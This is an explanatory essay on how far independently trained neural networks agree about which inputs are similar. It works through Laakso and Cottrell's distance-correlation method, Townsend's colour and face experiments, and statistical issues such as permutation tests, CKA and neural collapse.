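# Agreement between independently trained neural networks about what is similar to what: what it shows and what it does not

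## Prototypes, similarity rankings and how two networks are compared

An artificial neural network is a computer model that learns to sort inputs, such as photographs of faces, by adjusting many internal numbers until its answers are correct. If two networks learn separately from the same photographs, their internal numbers will differ. But each network places some faces closer together than others, and two faces that are close in one network tend to be close in the other. Philosophers discussed this kind of agreement in the 1990s, in a dispute over whether different networks could share a concept, and researchers now measure it in large AI models.

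In a master's thesis in philosophy, *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) trained twenty networks to name the person in a photograph, using eight photographs of each of ten people. The networks started from different random numbers but largely agreed about which of the ten people were most alike. Pairs of networks scored 0.81 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In one network Townsend examined closely, the seventh and tenth people were the most alike and the first and eighth the least. Townsend compared their photographs side by side and found it unclear whether people would agree with this order, or what in the pictures produced it.

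### How a category becomes a point

Townsend's networks have three layers of units. The input layer takes its values from the picture. The output layer has one unit per person, and training pushes the right person's unit towards 1 and all the others towards 0. The hidden layer is between these two. A hidden unit multiplies each value it receives by a connection weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The result is the unit's activation.

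Training begins with random weights. The usual method, backpropagation, repeatedly compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because the starting weights are random, and usually the order of the examples is too, two networks can reach the same accuracy with very different weights. "Independently trained" means only that the networks were trained in separate runs from separate random starting weights, often on the same pictures with the same labels.

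When a trained network receives a photograph, each hidden unit takes on an activation value, and the list of these values is the photograph's activation vector. Just as two numbers fix a point on graph paper, a list of eighty numbers fixes a point in a space with eighty axes, one for each hidden unit. This is the network's activation space. The distance between two points in it is calculated as it is on paper, by squaring the difference along each axis, adding the squares and taking the square root.

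Suppose a network with two hidden units sorts images into cats, dogs and lorries. Each image can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the activations of the two units. Three cat images are at (0.1, 0.7), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.8), three dog images at (0.4, 0.8), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.7), and three lorries at (0.7, 0.3), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1). The cats and dogs are side by side near the top, the lorries are towards the bottom right, and two straight lines separate the three groups. A category's prototype is the average of its points, which is (0.2, 0.8) for cats, (0.5, 0.8) for dogs and (0.8, 0.2) for lorries. The distance between the cat and dog prototypes is 0.30, between dogs and lorries 0.67, and between cats and lorries 0.85. The network's similarity ranking lists these pairs from nearest to farthest.

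The labels did not require this ranking. The target outputs for the three categories are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are all equally far apart. A network could meet those targets even if it placed the cats next to the lorries, as long as the groups stayed separable. It is therefore a real finding when separate training runs produce the same ranking. Paul Churchland, the philosopher whose work prompted these comparisons, went further. According to Townsend, he held that the distances between prototypes reflect how similar the categories are, and that a point's distance from its own prototype reflects how atypical the example is.

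### Correlating the distances

One cannot simply lay one network's activation space over another's, because a given unit in one network has no particular counterpart in the other, and the two hidden layers may differ in size. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised this objection against Churchland, arguing that without a way to match the axes, nobody could establish that two networks represent anything alike. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered with a method that compares only distances, so the axes don't need to be matched.

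It works as follows. Choose m items and present them to both networks. Within each network, compute the distance between every two of the m points. There are m(m − 1)/2 such pairs, so each network yields a list of that length. Put both lists in the same order, so that the entry for a given pair stands in the same place in each, and compute Pearson's correlation coefficient between them:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

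Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two networks' distances for the i-th pair of items, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of those distances over all pairs. The coefficient is 1 when one network's distances are an exact increasing linear function of the other's, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they are an exact decreasing linear function, so that long distances in one network correspond to short ones in the other.

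In this example, two networks each have prototypes for four people, Ana, Ben, Cy and Dee, at positions invented to give whole-number distances. Network X has two hidden units and places the prototypes at (0, 0), (3, 4), (12, 16) and (18, 24). Network Y has three hidden units and places them at (25, 0, 0), (14, 0, 0), (9, 7.2, 9.6) and (0, 0, 0). The six distances between the prototypes have something in common across the two networks, although the coordinates have nothing obvious in common.

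| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y | X minus its mean | Y minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 5 | 11 | −12.5 | −5.33 | 66.7 |
| Ana–Cy | 20 | 20 | 2.5 | 3.67 | 9.2 |
| Ana–Dee | 30 | 25 | 12.5 | 8.67 | 108.3 |
| Ben–Cy | 15 | 13 | −2.5 | −3.33 | 8.3 |
| Ben–Dee | 25 | 14 | 7.5 | −2.33 | −17.5 |
| Cy–Dee | 10 | 15 | −7.5 | −1.33 | 10.0 |

The products add up to 185. The squared deviations add up to 437.5 for X and 135.3 for Y, and the square root of their product is 243.3, so r = 185/243.3 = 0.76. Five of the six pairs raise the correlation. Ben and Dee lower it because they are the second-farthest pair in network X but the third-nearest in network Y.

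Comparing distances ignores several kinds of difference between networks. Shifting every point by the same amount doesn't change the distances, because the shift cancels in the subtraction. Neither does rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement, and renumbering the hidden units is a special case of this. Doubling every activation doubles every distance, but Pearson's r divides out the factor. The networks can also have different numbers of hidden units, because the length of the list of distances depends only on m.

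Less obviously, adding a constant to every distance also leaves r unchanged, so an r of 1 does not guarantee that two arrangements have the same shape. If the distances between four points are 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in one network, and the matching distances in another are 105, 110, 115, 120, 125 and 130, the two sets correlate perfectly. But in the first network the farthest pair is six times as far apart as the nearest. In the second it is only about a quarter farther apart, and the four points form something close to a regular pyramid.

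The choice of which distances to compare matters as much as the formula. Laakso and Cottrell used an all-points comparison, which includes the distances between the points for all the individual inputs. With Townsend's eighty photographs, that gives 3,160 distances per network. Townsend added two narrower comparisons. The prototype comparison uses only the distances between category averages, of which there are 45 for ten people. The within-category comparison takes the distances between photographs of a single person (28 for eight photographs), correlates them across the two networks, and averages the correlations over all the people. Townsend points out that prototypes also make it possible to compare networks that have never received the same photographs, provided that they sort the same people.

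### What a correlation implies about rankings

A correlation r between two networks' similarity scores can be translated into an expected rate of disagreement about which of two pairs of faces is more alike. The correlation is not itself a percentage of agreement, so a value of 0.81 should not be read as 81% agreement.

If the two lists of distances were jointly normal (bell-shaped, with a linear relation between them), the share of opposite answers would be arccos(r)/π. To see why, let U be the difference between the two distances in one network and V the same difference in the other. The networks disagree when U and V have opposite signs. U and V are also jointly normal, with mean zero and correlation r, so after rescaling both to unit variance, V = rU + √(1 − r²)W, where W is independent of U and has the same distribution. The point (U, W) is then equally likely to lie in any direction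 from the origin. The lines U = 0 and V = 0 cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the signs differ only in two opposite wedges of that angle. Together the wedges cover 2·arccos(r) of the full 2π, which is a share of arccos(r)/π.

| r | Comparisons that the two networks order oppositely |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 11% |
| 0.81 | 20% |
| 0.07 | 48% |
| 0 | 50% |

The three non-zero values of r all come from Townsend's face networks, under different conditions. Ten prototypes give 45 distances, which can be compared with each other in 990 pairs. At r = 0.81, two networks that "largely agree" still order about 200 of these pairs, or one in five, differently. At r = 0.07, they disagree on about half the pairs, roughly as they would by chance.

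The formula is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes that distances are normally distributed, and real distances cannot fall below zero. Its prediction is fairly close for Ana, Ben, Cy and Dee. Their six distances give fifteen comparisons, and networks X and Y disagree on the order in three of them, or 20%, compared with the predicted 22.5%. Reversals tend to occur between pairs whose distances are nearly equal. Both networks rank Ana and Ben as the most similar pair and Ana and Dee as the least similar.

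Conversely, if one network stretches its long distances more than its short ones, r drops below 1 but the ranking stays the same. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations for this reason. They were comparing computer models with brain scans. A scanner may distort the distances in an unknown, non-linear way, so they thought it safer to assume that a model predicts only the order. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks, and for networks X and Y it is 0.71. Kendall's tau is the share of comparisons in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, here 12/15 − 3/15 = 0.60. All three numbers describe the same six pairs of distances, so anyone reporting "the correlation" needs to say which one they mean.

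### Forty-five distances from ten faces

The forty-five distances are not independent, because they come from only ten prototypes and moving one prototype changes nine of them. An ordinary significance test for r assumes independent observations, so its assumption fails here. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) describe this dependence as one of the main obstacles to drawing general conclusions from such tables, because each added item brings a whole row of linked distances.

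The standard remedy is a permutation test, which statisticians call the Mantel test when it compares two distance tables. Researchers keep one network's table fixed, shuffle the item names in the other, so that Ana's point now counts as Cy's, for example, and compute r again. They repeat this for many shuffles, or for all possible shuffles if there are few. The p-value is the share of shuffles, including the original order, in which r is at least as high as the observed value. Because the test shuffles whole items rather than single distances, every shuffled table keeps the dependencies among distances that a real table has.

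Four people can be listed in only 24 orders, so one can check them all. Only one order gives a higher correlation than the observed 0.76. Listing network Y's four people in reverse, so that Dee's point counts as Ana's and Cy's as Ben's, gives r = 0.80. Including the original order, two of the 24 reach at least 0.76, so p = 0.083, which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The ordinary test gives a one-sided p of 0.04, which is significant, but it is the wrong test here because it treats the six distances as independent.

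Nili and colleagues put the minimum for the permutation test at seven items, because six allow only 720 orders, and their software does not run the test on fewer than twenty. Ten face prototypes fall between the two figures. The test can show whether the two tables are related at all, but not whether one pair of networks matches better than another. To compare pairs, Schütt and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, leave out the distance between an item and its own copy, and recompute the score. The spread of scores over many draws shows how far the result depends on the particular items used.

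### Other scores for the same match

Correlating distances is one of a family of methods called representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They faced a version of the problem of matching axes, because nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recorded brain cell or spot in a scan. They solved it by making a table of dissimilarities between items for each system and comparing the tables.

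The method leaves two choices open: how to measure dissimilarity within a system and how to compare the resulting tables. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) report that Kriegeskorte's group measured dissimilarity as one minus Pearson's correlation between activation patterns and compared the tables with Spearman's coefficient. Ten years earlier, Laakso and Cottrell had used essentially the same method, but with Euclidean distance to measure dissimilarity and Pearson's r to compare the tables.

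These choices determine which differences between networks affect the comparison. Rotations don't change Euclidean distances. They can change one minus the correlation between patterns, but that measure is unaffected by the overall strength of the response to an item, so a pattern and the same pattern at double strength have a dissimilarity of zero. Comparing the tables with Spearman's coefficient removes the effect of any stretching that keeps the distances in order.

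Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, has become a common score for large networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Subtract from each unit's activations that unit's average over all the items. Write the results for one network as a matrix X, with a row for every item and a column for every unit, and do the same for the other network to get Y. In its simplest, linear form,

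CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent recipe starts from each network's table of dot products between items, a dot product being large when two items lie far from the centre in the same direction. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add everything up, and divide by the sizes of the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. Shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale do not affect it. Stretching a single direction does.

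Researchers disagree about whether stretching should matter. A network's next layer could undo any reversible linear change to the activations, including stretching, and leave the output unchanged, so some researchers have wanted a score that disregards all such changes. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a score would discard too much information. A linear change combined with a shift can turn any triangle into any other, so a score that disregarded both would treat every pair of networks with three categories in a plane as identical. More generally, they prove that once a layer has at least as many units as there are items, a score that disregards all reversible linear changes cannot distinguish one full-rank set of activations from another. They also argue that a score should keep information about scale, because training is sensitive to it and networks from different random starts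 resemble each other in the directions along which their activations vary most.

For networks X and Y, CKA is 0.88 and the correlation of distances is 0.76. The higher CKA does not indicate a better match, because the two scales have different zero points. Over all 24 ways of shuffling the names, the correlation averages exactly 0, while CKA averages 0.42. With few items, a middling CKA may therefore be no higher than chance. Klabunde and colleagues pass on the advice to use a corrected estimate, especially when a layer has more units than there are items.

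Nearest-neighbour overlap deliberately discards most of the geometry. It takes each item's k closest neighbours in each network, computes the share that the two sets have in common, and averages over the items. It ignores distances outside the neighbourhood and the order within it. Suppose that k = 1 and that, in both networks X and Y, Ana's nearest neighbour is Ben and Ben's is Ana. Cy and Dee are each other's nearest neighbours in X, but in Y the nearest neighbour of both is Ben. The overlap is 0.5, where chance would give a third. For k = 2, the neighbourhoods coincide for all four people and the overlap is 1, where chance would give two thirds. An overlap figure is hard to interpret without k and the number of items. Definitions also vary. The version in Klabunde and colleagues divides the number of shared neighbours by the number found in either network, so five shared neighbours with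 k = 10 give an overlap of a third rather than a half.

Churchland had an index of his own, which compares the lengths directly. Where AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network and A′B′ the matching distance in the other, it is

1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

taken over all pairs. As it stands the index depends on overall scale. Townsend reports that Churchland also suggested a correction, which multiplies every A′B′ by the ratio of the two networks' total lengths. Networks X and Y score 0.83 with the correction or without it.

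Churchland's index can be high even when two networks disagree about which faces are similar, if all the distances are of similar length. Suppose every distance in both networks lies between 9 and 11. The fraction is then at most 2/20, so the index is at least 0.9, regardless of which faces are close together. Something like this happened with Townsend's smaller face networks, which had 5 to 25 hidden units. Their prototypes scored 0.94 on the index, which means that matching distances differed by roughly an eighth on average. But the correlation of the prototype distances was only 0.07, so the networks had almost nothing in common in how they ranked the faces by similarity.

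## Experiments with small networks that sort colours and faces

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that sort colours. Their data came from a database of spectrophotometer readings, which measure how much light a coloured sample reflects at each wavelength. Each sample had 61 values, for wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. They used the 627 samples classed as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each network had five output units, one for each colour name.

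They wanted to know whether networks given the same colours in different forms would still agree, and they compared this to species whose sense organs encode the same light differently. For the first experiment, they kept 12 of the 61 readings and prepared four versions of the data.

| Encoding | Input units | What the units receive |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | Each reading as a number between 0 and 1 |
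| Binary | 96 | Each reading as an eight-digit binary number, one unit per digit |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each reading as a bump of activation spread over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, one unit per digit |

The sequential encoding leaves out the light. It still carries some information about colour, because the list runs through the colours in turn, beginning with 115 reds and 120 yellows. But it distorts the distances between samples. Samples 245 and 345 are exactly as far apart in this code as samples 244 and 245. Samples 459 and 460 are neighbours in the list, but they are nine times as far apart in the code as 244 and 245, because the last digit drops from 9 to 0.

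For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different starting weights. They presented all 627 samples to every network, which gave 196,251 pairwise distances per network, and correlated these distances between networks. The correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87. Between networks with different encodings, the correlations were above 0.8 among the real, binary and gaussian encodings. The sequential networks correlated somewhat less with the rest.

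The agreement across encodings is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the four encodings were already alike. Laakso and Cottrell had expected them to differ, but the distances between samples in the real and gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, so both encodings gave the networks practically the same similarities to start with. The binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Binary code disturbs the distances because a tiny step in a reading can change many digits, as when 127 (01111111) becomes 128 (10000000). Networks trained on binary inputs did end up more like the real and gaussian networks than their inputs were. Only the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the others, and the networks trained on them agreed least with the rest.

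### Hidden layers of different sizes

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell kept only the real and sequential encodings, used all 61 readings for the real one, and varied the hidden layer from one unit to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Networks of the other sizes agreed closely, with a mean correlation of 0.934 for each encoding. Ten further networks per encoding, all with five hidden units, averaged 0.929 on the real encoding and 0.944 on the sequential one. Changing the size of the hidden layer therefore made hardly any more difference than changing the starting weights.

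The networks did not simply copy the arrangement of their inputs. Distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances in the raw inputs at only 0.232 on average for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one. If two networks shared only what each took from its inputs, their correlation would be roughly the squares of these figures, 0.05 and 0.11 respectively. An agreement of 0.934 must have another source, and the labels are the obvious candidate, since any network that solves the task has to keep the five colours apart.

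Laakso and Cottrell's conclusion that networks of different sizes reach "essentially identical" structures is a little strong. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, two networks with a correlation of 0.934 still differ on which of two pairs is closer in about 12% of comparisons.

Agreement between the two encodings was far lower, at about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason is that these networks had less training. In the first experiment, a network could go through the samples up to 10,000 times. In the second, they stopped training after the 500th pass if the error on held-back samples had not fallen for 50 passes. Their explanation is plausible, because longer training may pull samples of the same colour closer together until the distances depend mostly on the shared labels. But the same short training produced agreement of 0.93 within each encoding. The encodings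 had also changed slightly since the first experiment, so training time is not the only possible cause.

There is therefore strong evidence that networks with the same inputs and labels converge on similar distances, but the evidence that networks with really different inputs do so is much weaker. The first finding held up when Townsend reran the full set of experiments after Laakso and Cottrell published an extended version of their study in 2000. The results were similar, with small differences due to chance and to training details that the original does not specify.

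The agreement does not extend to the connection weights. Townsend describes a test by the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who correlated the weights of a group of colour networks directly. The correlations varied at random, although all the networks had learned to separate the colours.

### Faces: large and small networks

Townsend's face networks gave a more mixed result. Townsend used two sets of greyscale photographs. The ten people described earlier come from the California Facial Expressions set (CAFE), in which each person shows eight expressions, such as anger, fear and surprise. The Yale set has eleven photographs of each of fifteen people, which vary in expression, lighting and whether the person wears glasses.

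For each collection, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 with small hidden layers, five of each size from 5 to 25 units. Townsend used 75% of the photographs for training, 15% to decide when to stop training, and the remaining 10% to test whether the networks could name people in photographs they had not trained on. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of networks in each group.

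| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Prototypes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Within category | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The small networks named the right person in 99.6% of all the CAFE photographs and 99.0% of the Yale ones, and in 97.6% and 95.0% of those held back for testing. Yet their prototype distances were almost unrelated from one network to another. The all-points comparison alone would not have revealed this, since its high values of 0.83 and 0.74 can come largely from every network grouping photographs of the same person together.

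The large networks agreed on all three comparisons. Within a category, they agreed better on the Yale photographs than on the CAFE ones, probably because of the lighting. Lighting a face from the left or the right changes much of the picture, whoever is in it, so different networks will tend to place the same photographs far apart. A change of expression alters less of the image.

The large networks are hard to compare with the small ones because the large ones all had the same number of hidden units, whereas the small ones came in 21 sizes. Only 210 of the 5,460 pairs in each small group match networks of equal size, so the average of 0.07 comes almost entirely from pairs of different sizes, such as a 6-unit network and a 19-unit one. The average also can't be used to tell whether agreement rises between 5 and 25 units, and Townsend trained no face networks between 25 and 80. Size differences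 alone are unlikely to explain such a low figure, though, because Townsend's colour networks varied just as much in size and agreed very well.

Townsend tentatively offers two explanations. The small networks may have lacked the capacity to encode relations between people that the task did not require, or separating the people may be the only structure that matters in practice in a task this limited. The number of units alone cannot account for the lack of capacity in the first explanation, because Townsend also trained networks with 5 to 25 hidden units to sort ten hues, and their prototype distances correlated at 0.97. Ten hues form a ring, which fits into two dimensions, but ten faces may differ in many unrelated ways. A small hidden layer might then have to leave out some of these differences, and each network might leave out different ones. Nobody has tested this on these networks.

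Townsend reports how strongly the learned distances correlate with distances in the raw inputs for the colour networks, but not for the large face networks. It is therefore unclear how much of the face networks' agreement of 0.81 and 0.82 was already in the pixels.

### Which faces the networks placed together

Townsend compared the nearest and farthest pairs in one CAFE network and also ordered the other nine people by their distance from the first person, but had doubts about whether people would agree with either the comparison or the order. The results from the Yale photographs were slightly more encouraging. For one network, Townsend thought some viewers might agree that the nearest pair looked more alike than the farthest pair, but again saw no reason to expect a consensus on the complete order.

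These are one researcher's impressions of one network per collection. The doubt is reasonable, but Townsend did not ask anyone to rate the faces, so the experiment does not measure how closely the networks agree with people. The correlation of 0.81 shows only that the other large CAFE networks would produce a broadly similar order.

Gender would be an obvious way for people to group faces, and Townsend had a particular reason to look for it, because an earlier face network had placed male and female faces in separate regions of activation space. Cottrell had helped to build that network, Churchland used it as a leading example, and it was the source of the number 80. The groupings in Townsend's networks did not necessarily follow gender. Townsend attributes the difference to training, since the older network had output units for male and female and the new ones had output units only for names.

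But Townsend's own account of the older network allows another explanation. Its builders first trained the hidden layer to compress and reproduce the photographs, without any labels, and then trained the connections from that layer to the outputs for name and gender. The separation by gender may therefore have come from the photographs themselves, and the two sets of networks may differ because one learned to reproduce whole faces and the other learned only to name them.

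### Hue, lightness and saturation

For the largest experiment, Townsend returned to colour and trained 660 networks on samples from the Munsell system, which arranges colour chips by hue, lightness (which Munsell called value) and saturation (chroma). Some networks were trained to name a chip's hue, others its lightness level and others its saturation level.

The first set of chips was the 627 that Laakso and Cottrell had used. The second had 1,269 chips, with readings at 421 wavelengths and ten hues instead of five. There were again five networks of each size, with up to 25 hidden units. The smallest networks had two hidden units for hue and lightness on the first set, and five for the other tasks.

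| Task | Correct on new chips | All points | Prototypes | Within category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hues, 627 chips | 99.4% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 8 lightness levels, 627 chips | 97.4% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 7 saturation levels, 627 chips | 80.9% | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 10 hues, 1,269 chips | 96.9% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 8 lightness levels, 1,269 chips | 99.8% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 7 saturation levels, 1,269 chips | 87.4% | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

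The prototype distances agree almost perfectly, far more than those of the small face networks do. Agreement within categories is only moderate for hue and lightness. The lowest value, 0.48, implies by the rule of thumb that two networks give opposite answers for about a third of the comparisons between chips of the same lightness.

Accuracy is a poor guide to agreement between networks. The saturation networks made the most mistakes and had the highest prototype agreement, while the small face networks made few mistakes and had almost no prototype agreement. The kind of category probably matters more. Saturation and lightness levels have a natural order, unlike the people in a set of photographs. Chips at neighbouring levels reflect light in similar ways, so networks are likely to place those levels close together.

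The experiment also shows that two hidden units can be enough to classify five hues. Laakso and Cottrell's two-unit networks had failed, but Townsend's hue networks, which started at two units and used a different training procedure, classified 99.9% of all chips correctly on average.

In Townsend's plots of the two hidden units, the five prototypes lie in an arrangement that looks like the colour wheel. Many of the individual chips lie along the edges and in the corners of the activation space, where the hidden units are close to their highest or lowest values, rather than clustering neatly around the prototypes. Laakso and Cottrell had pointed out in 2006 that networks trained by backpropagation tend to do this, whereas Churchland's drawings put the prototype in the middle of its region. A prototype still usefully summarises where a category lies, but there may be few actual examples near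 it.

Because each chip had three labels, Townsend could change the task without changing the inputs. In the all-points comparison, networks that sorted the chips by different properties correlated as follows.

| Tasks compared | 627 chips | 1,269 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and lightness | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Hue and saturation | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Lightness and saturation | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Networks with the same task scored between 0.78 and 0.96 on this measure. The inputs and general design were the same whether or not the networks shared a task, so most of the difference must come from the labels. This comparison is the clearest control in either study, and it shows that receiving the same colours is not enough to make any two networks agree this closely. It does not cover the prototypes, because a network that sorts by hue and one that sorts by lightness have no categories in common to compare.

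Townsend also compared networks across the two sets of chips, using only the 627 chips and the categories that both sets shared. The prototype distances correlated at 0.90 for hue and 0.97 for lightness and saturation. Networks can thus agree closely even if one has learned ten hues from 421 readings per chip and the other has learned five hues from 61 readings per chip. However, the data were not independent, because the larger set contains the same 627 colours.

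### The match with the Munsell system

Agreement between networks does not establish whether their shared arrangement matches anything outside them. Townsend compared the distances between prototypes, each the average of all the readings for one category, with distances taken from the Munsell system. For hue, Townsend placed the five or ten hues at equal intervals around a circle, in Munsell's order. For lightness and saturation, the distance between two levels was the difference between their Munsell numbers. The last column of this table gives the result, and the first shows how closely the learned prototype distances match those in the raw inputs.

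| Task | Learned prototypes and raw inputs | Learned prototypes and Munsell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hues, 627 chips | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 8 lightness levels, 627 chips | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 7 saturation levels, 627 chips | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 hues, 1,269 chips | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 8 lightness levels, 1,269 chips | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 7 saturation levels, 1,269 chips | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The match for five hues is based on only ten distances. Five equally spaced points on a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for all other pairs. The comparison therefore tests only whether neighbours on the colour wheel are closer together than other pairs of hues.

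The correlation is a fairly sharp test of whether a network has the hues in the right order. If a network formed a perfect ring but swapped two neighbouring hues, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.2. An average of 0.89 therefore suggests that most of the 120 networks had the order right. But there are only twelve ways to arrange five hues in a ring, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so even a perfect match in a single network would have a p-value of one in twelve, or 0.083, in a permutation test. The other 119 networks do not add 119 independent pieces of evidence, because they learned from the same chips and labels.

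Ten hues make a much better test, because they have 45 distances with five different values and can be arranged in a ring in 181,440 ways. The correlation of 0.97 in this case is the strongest evidence that the networks reproduce the order of the colour wheel.

The raw readings already contained much of this structure. The same product as before gives an estimate of how strongly the prototype distances of two networks would correlate if the networks shared only what they took from the averaged readings: between 0.58 and 0.77, depending on the task. The actual correlations are between 0.92 and 0.98, so training added something that the networks have in common.

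The same goes for the match with Munsell. Townsend does not report how well the averaged readings match the system, but limits can be calculated from the two columns of the table. A correlation r can be treated as an angle of arccos(r) between two lists of distances. For ten hues, the learned distances are at an angle of 36° to the raw ones and 14° to the Munsell ones. The angle between the raw and Munsell distances must therefore be between 22° and 50°, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.93 and 0.64. This calculation is approximate because the figures are averages over many networks, but it implies that averaging the readings for each hue, without any network, would give at least a moderate match with the colour wheel.

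Townsend writes that the networks' structures match human colour judgements, but strictly they match the layout of the Munsell system, which people built on such judgements. No one rated how similar these chips were. The Munsell system also supplied the chips and the labels, so human judgement influenced the experiment before training began. The labels did not dictate the result, but they determined which chips went into each average, and averaging other groups of chips might have produced a less familiar pattern.

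Another comparison shows how much the match depends on averaging. Townsend gave each chip a position in the three-dimensional Munsell colour solid, where lightness increases from bottom to top, hue changes around the central axis and saturation increases outwards. For the lightness networks, the match between prototype distances and distances in the solid was 0.95. When Townsend compared all the chips individually, it fell to 0.16 for the smaller set and 0.15 for the larger. A vivid red and a vivid blue of equal lightness are far apart in the solid, but a network that sorts only by lightness can do so without separating them.

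## How a correlation can be high when finer structure differs

Townsend's small CAFE networks correlated at 0.83 over all points but at only 0.07 over prototypes. A short calculation shows that the higher correlation could come entirely from the separation between different people's photographs.

### Separation without a shared ranking

Of the 3,160 pairs of photographs, 280 show the same person and the other 2,880 show different people. Let p be the share of same-person pairs, 280/3,160 or about 0.089. Let D be the average distance for different-person pairs minus the average for same-person pairs. Distances vary around these averages with standard deviation s. Assume that this variation is independent between the two networks.

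The gap adds D²p(1 − p) to the variance of a network's distances, because that is the variance of a quantity that takes one value in a share p of cases and a value D higher in the rest. The unrelated variation adds s². The covariance between the networks comes from the gap alone, so it is also D²p(1 − p). If both networks have the same D and s, Pearson's r is the covariance divided by the variance:

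r = D²p(1 − p) / (D²p(1 − p) + s²)

A gap of about 7.8s would give r = 0.83 even if the networks shared no ranking of people and their prototype and within-category correlations were both around zero. For the Yale photographs, a gap of about 7s would be enough to produce the all-points correlation of 0.74.

Such a gap is large but believable for networks that name nearly every face correctly. The small face networks scored 0.94 on Churchland's index. If their prototype distances were unrelated and roughly normal, that score would mean that the distances varied by about a tenth around their average. A gap of 7.8 times this variation would put photographs of the same person about a sixth as far apart as photographs of different people. Separation could therefore explain the pattern, but this is unconfirmed because Townsend does not give the average distances within and between people.

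A rank correlation would help to show whether the networks agree on anything beyond separating same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Suppose both networks place every same-person pair closer together than every different-person pair, but their orderings within each kind are unrelated. Spearman's coefficient is then 3p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of same-person pairs. The width of the gap between the two kinds does not affect it, because their average ranks always differ by half the length of the list. For the CAFE photographs, the coefficient would be 0.24. A Pearson correlation of 0.83 with a Spearman coefficient of 0.24 or less would suggest that the networks agree only on the separation, while a much higher Spearman coefficient would require some further agreement.

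The effect depends heavily on the number of categories. With K equal categories and many examples in each, p is roughly 1/K. The gap is 7.8s throughout the following table.

| Number of categories | r from separation alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

With a thousand categories, then, the separation of single categories hardly affects the correlation, but a few broad groups can still raise it, even for prototypes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 categories. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) divides them into 522 kinds of artefact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others. About 44% of category pairs fall within a single group. If pairs from different groups are 3s farther apart than pairs within a group, the prototype distances of two networks will correlate at 0.69 even if the networks agree on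 nothing finer than the three groups. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) reports that the category similarity tables of various image networks have the same overall structure, with artefacts and animals as the main groups. A broad split could account for much of that resemblance.

A permutation test guards against this only if it shuffles the right units. Shuffling single photographs splits up each person's photographs, so the shuffled tables lose the separation between people and almost any two accurate networks will pass. A test for a shared ranking of people has to shuffle the people and keep each person's photographs together. Likewise, a test for agreement about animals has to shuffle animals only with other animals.

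### Prototypes at nearly equal distances

Long training can make categories almost equally similar to one another, which leaves very little ranking to compare. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image network on seven datasets with equal numbers of examples per category. They kept training long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the output, the points of each category moved close to their prototype, and the prototypes moved towards equal distances from one another. They named this neural collapse. Three fully collapsed prototypes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With C categories, the angle between any two prototypes, measured at their common centre, has a cosine of −1/(C − 1), so for ten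 categories the angle is about 96°.

According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), perfect collapse requires categories of equal size, consistent labels, and at most one more category than the layer has dimensions. Ten people could therefore be equally far apart in nine hidden units, but not in the five to eight units of Townsend's smallest networks.

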